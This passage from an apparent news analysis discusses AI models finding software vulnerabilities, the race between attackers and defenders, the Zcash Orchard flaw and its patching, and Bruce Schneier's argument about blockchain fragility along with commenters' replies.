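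ZODL's Josh Swihart answered that defenders use these tools too, and that developers now need them to match what attackers may already have. Swihart and Ben-Sasson don't really contradict each other. If attackers can search public code with AI, defenders have more reason to search it first, even though nobody can be sure of finding the flaws first.

An attacker in such a race needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. The attacker also doesn't have to notify maintainers or wait for a patch. By late May, Anthropic had by its own estimate reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source developers, who had patched 75. Some developers had asked it to slow down. curl took 29 days to release a fix for its high-severity flaw in the autumn, even after shortening its schedule. Zcash's developers were faster, closing Orchard to attackers about three days after Hornby's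 report.

Defenders can examine code before anyone uses it, and a fix usually stays in place. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to make software much safer in the long run, but warns of a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic sells these models, so it has reason to be optimistic about the long run, but less reason to publicize the danger.

The balance between auditors and attackers probably differs across parts of Zcash. The circuit is small and changes rarely, so each search by a friendly auditor leaves less for an attacker to find. Node software changes every few weeks, and every release gives both sides new code to search, as with the September crash in Zebra.

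Restricting Mythos also gave defenders a head start, but perhaps a short one. Hornby had found the Orchard flaw with a model that anyone could use, and by August several public models were scoring higher than Mythos on Semgrep's test. A clean result from June therefore loses value as better tools spread.

### Schneier's objection and the replies

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on Schneier on Security that nobody could tell whether anyone had used the Orchard flaw to steal money, and that "this fragility is the fundamental problem that makes blockchain such a bad idea". On this view, even if a clean audit reduced the risk of another flaw to 2%, a currency in which one missing equation can do unlimited, invisible damage would still be a poor place for savings.

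In the comments, Fidel Ramos accused Schneier of spreading fear and pointed to the planned Ironwood upgrade, which was supposed to let anyone prove that nobody had exploited the flaw. That was a reasonable reading of what Shielded Labs had promised at the time, but Ironwood can't prove this, because a forger could have withdrawn coins before the honest owners did.

Another commenter, pedroapero, objected that only Zcash has a supply that nobody can audit. This is overstated, since Monero and some other currencies also hide amounts, but it identifies a gap in Schneier's argument. Bitcoin's users noticed the 2010 forgery immediately. Damage goes unseen because amounts are hidden, so the problem counts against private currencies far more than against blockchains in general.

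Clive Robinson granted that Schneier's point had "technical truth" but thought blockchain's human problems were worse. One problem he named was that no outside authority can correct a mistake, which is true of both open and private ledgers. A bank that discovers a forged balance can cancel it and compensate the customer, but Zcash's developers could do neither.
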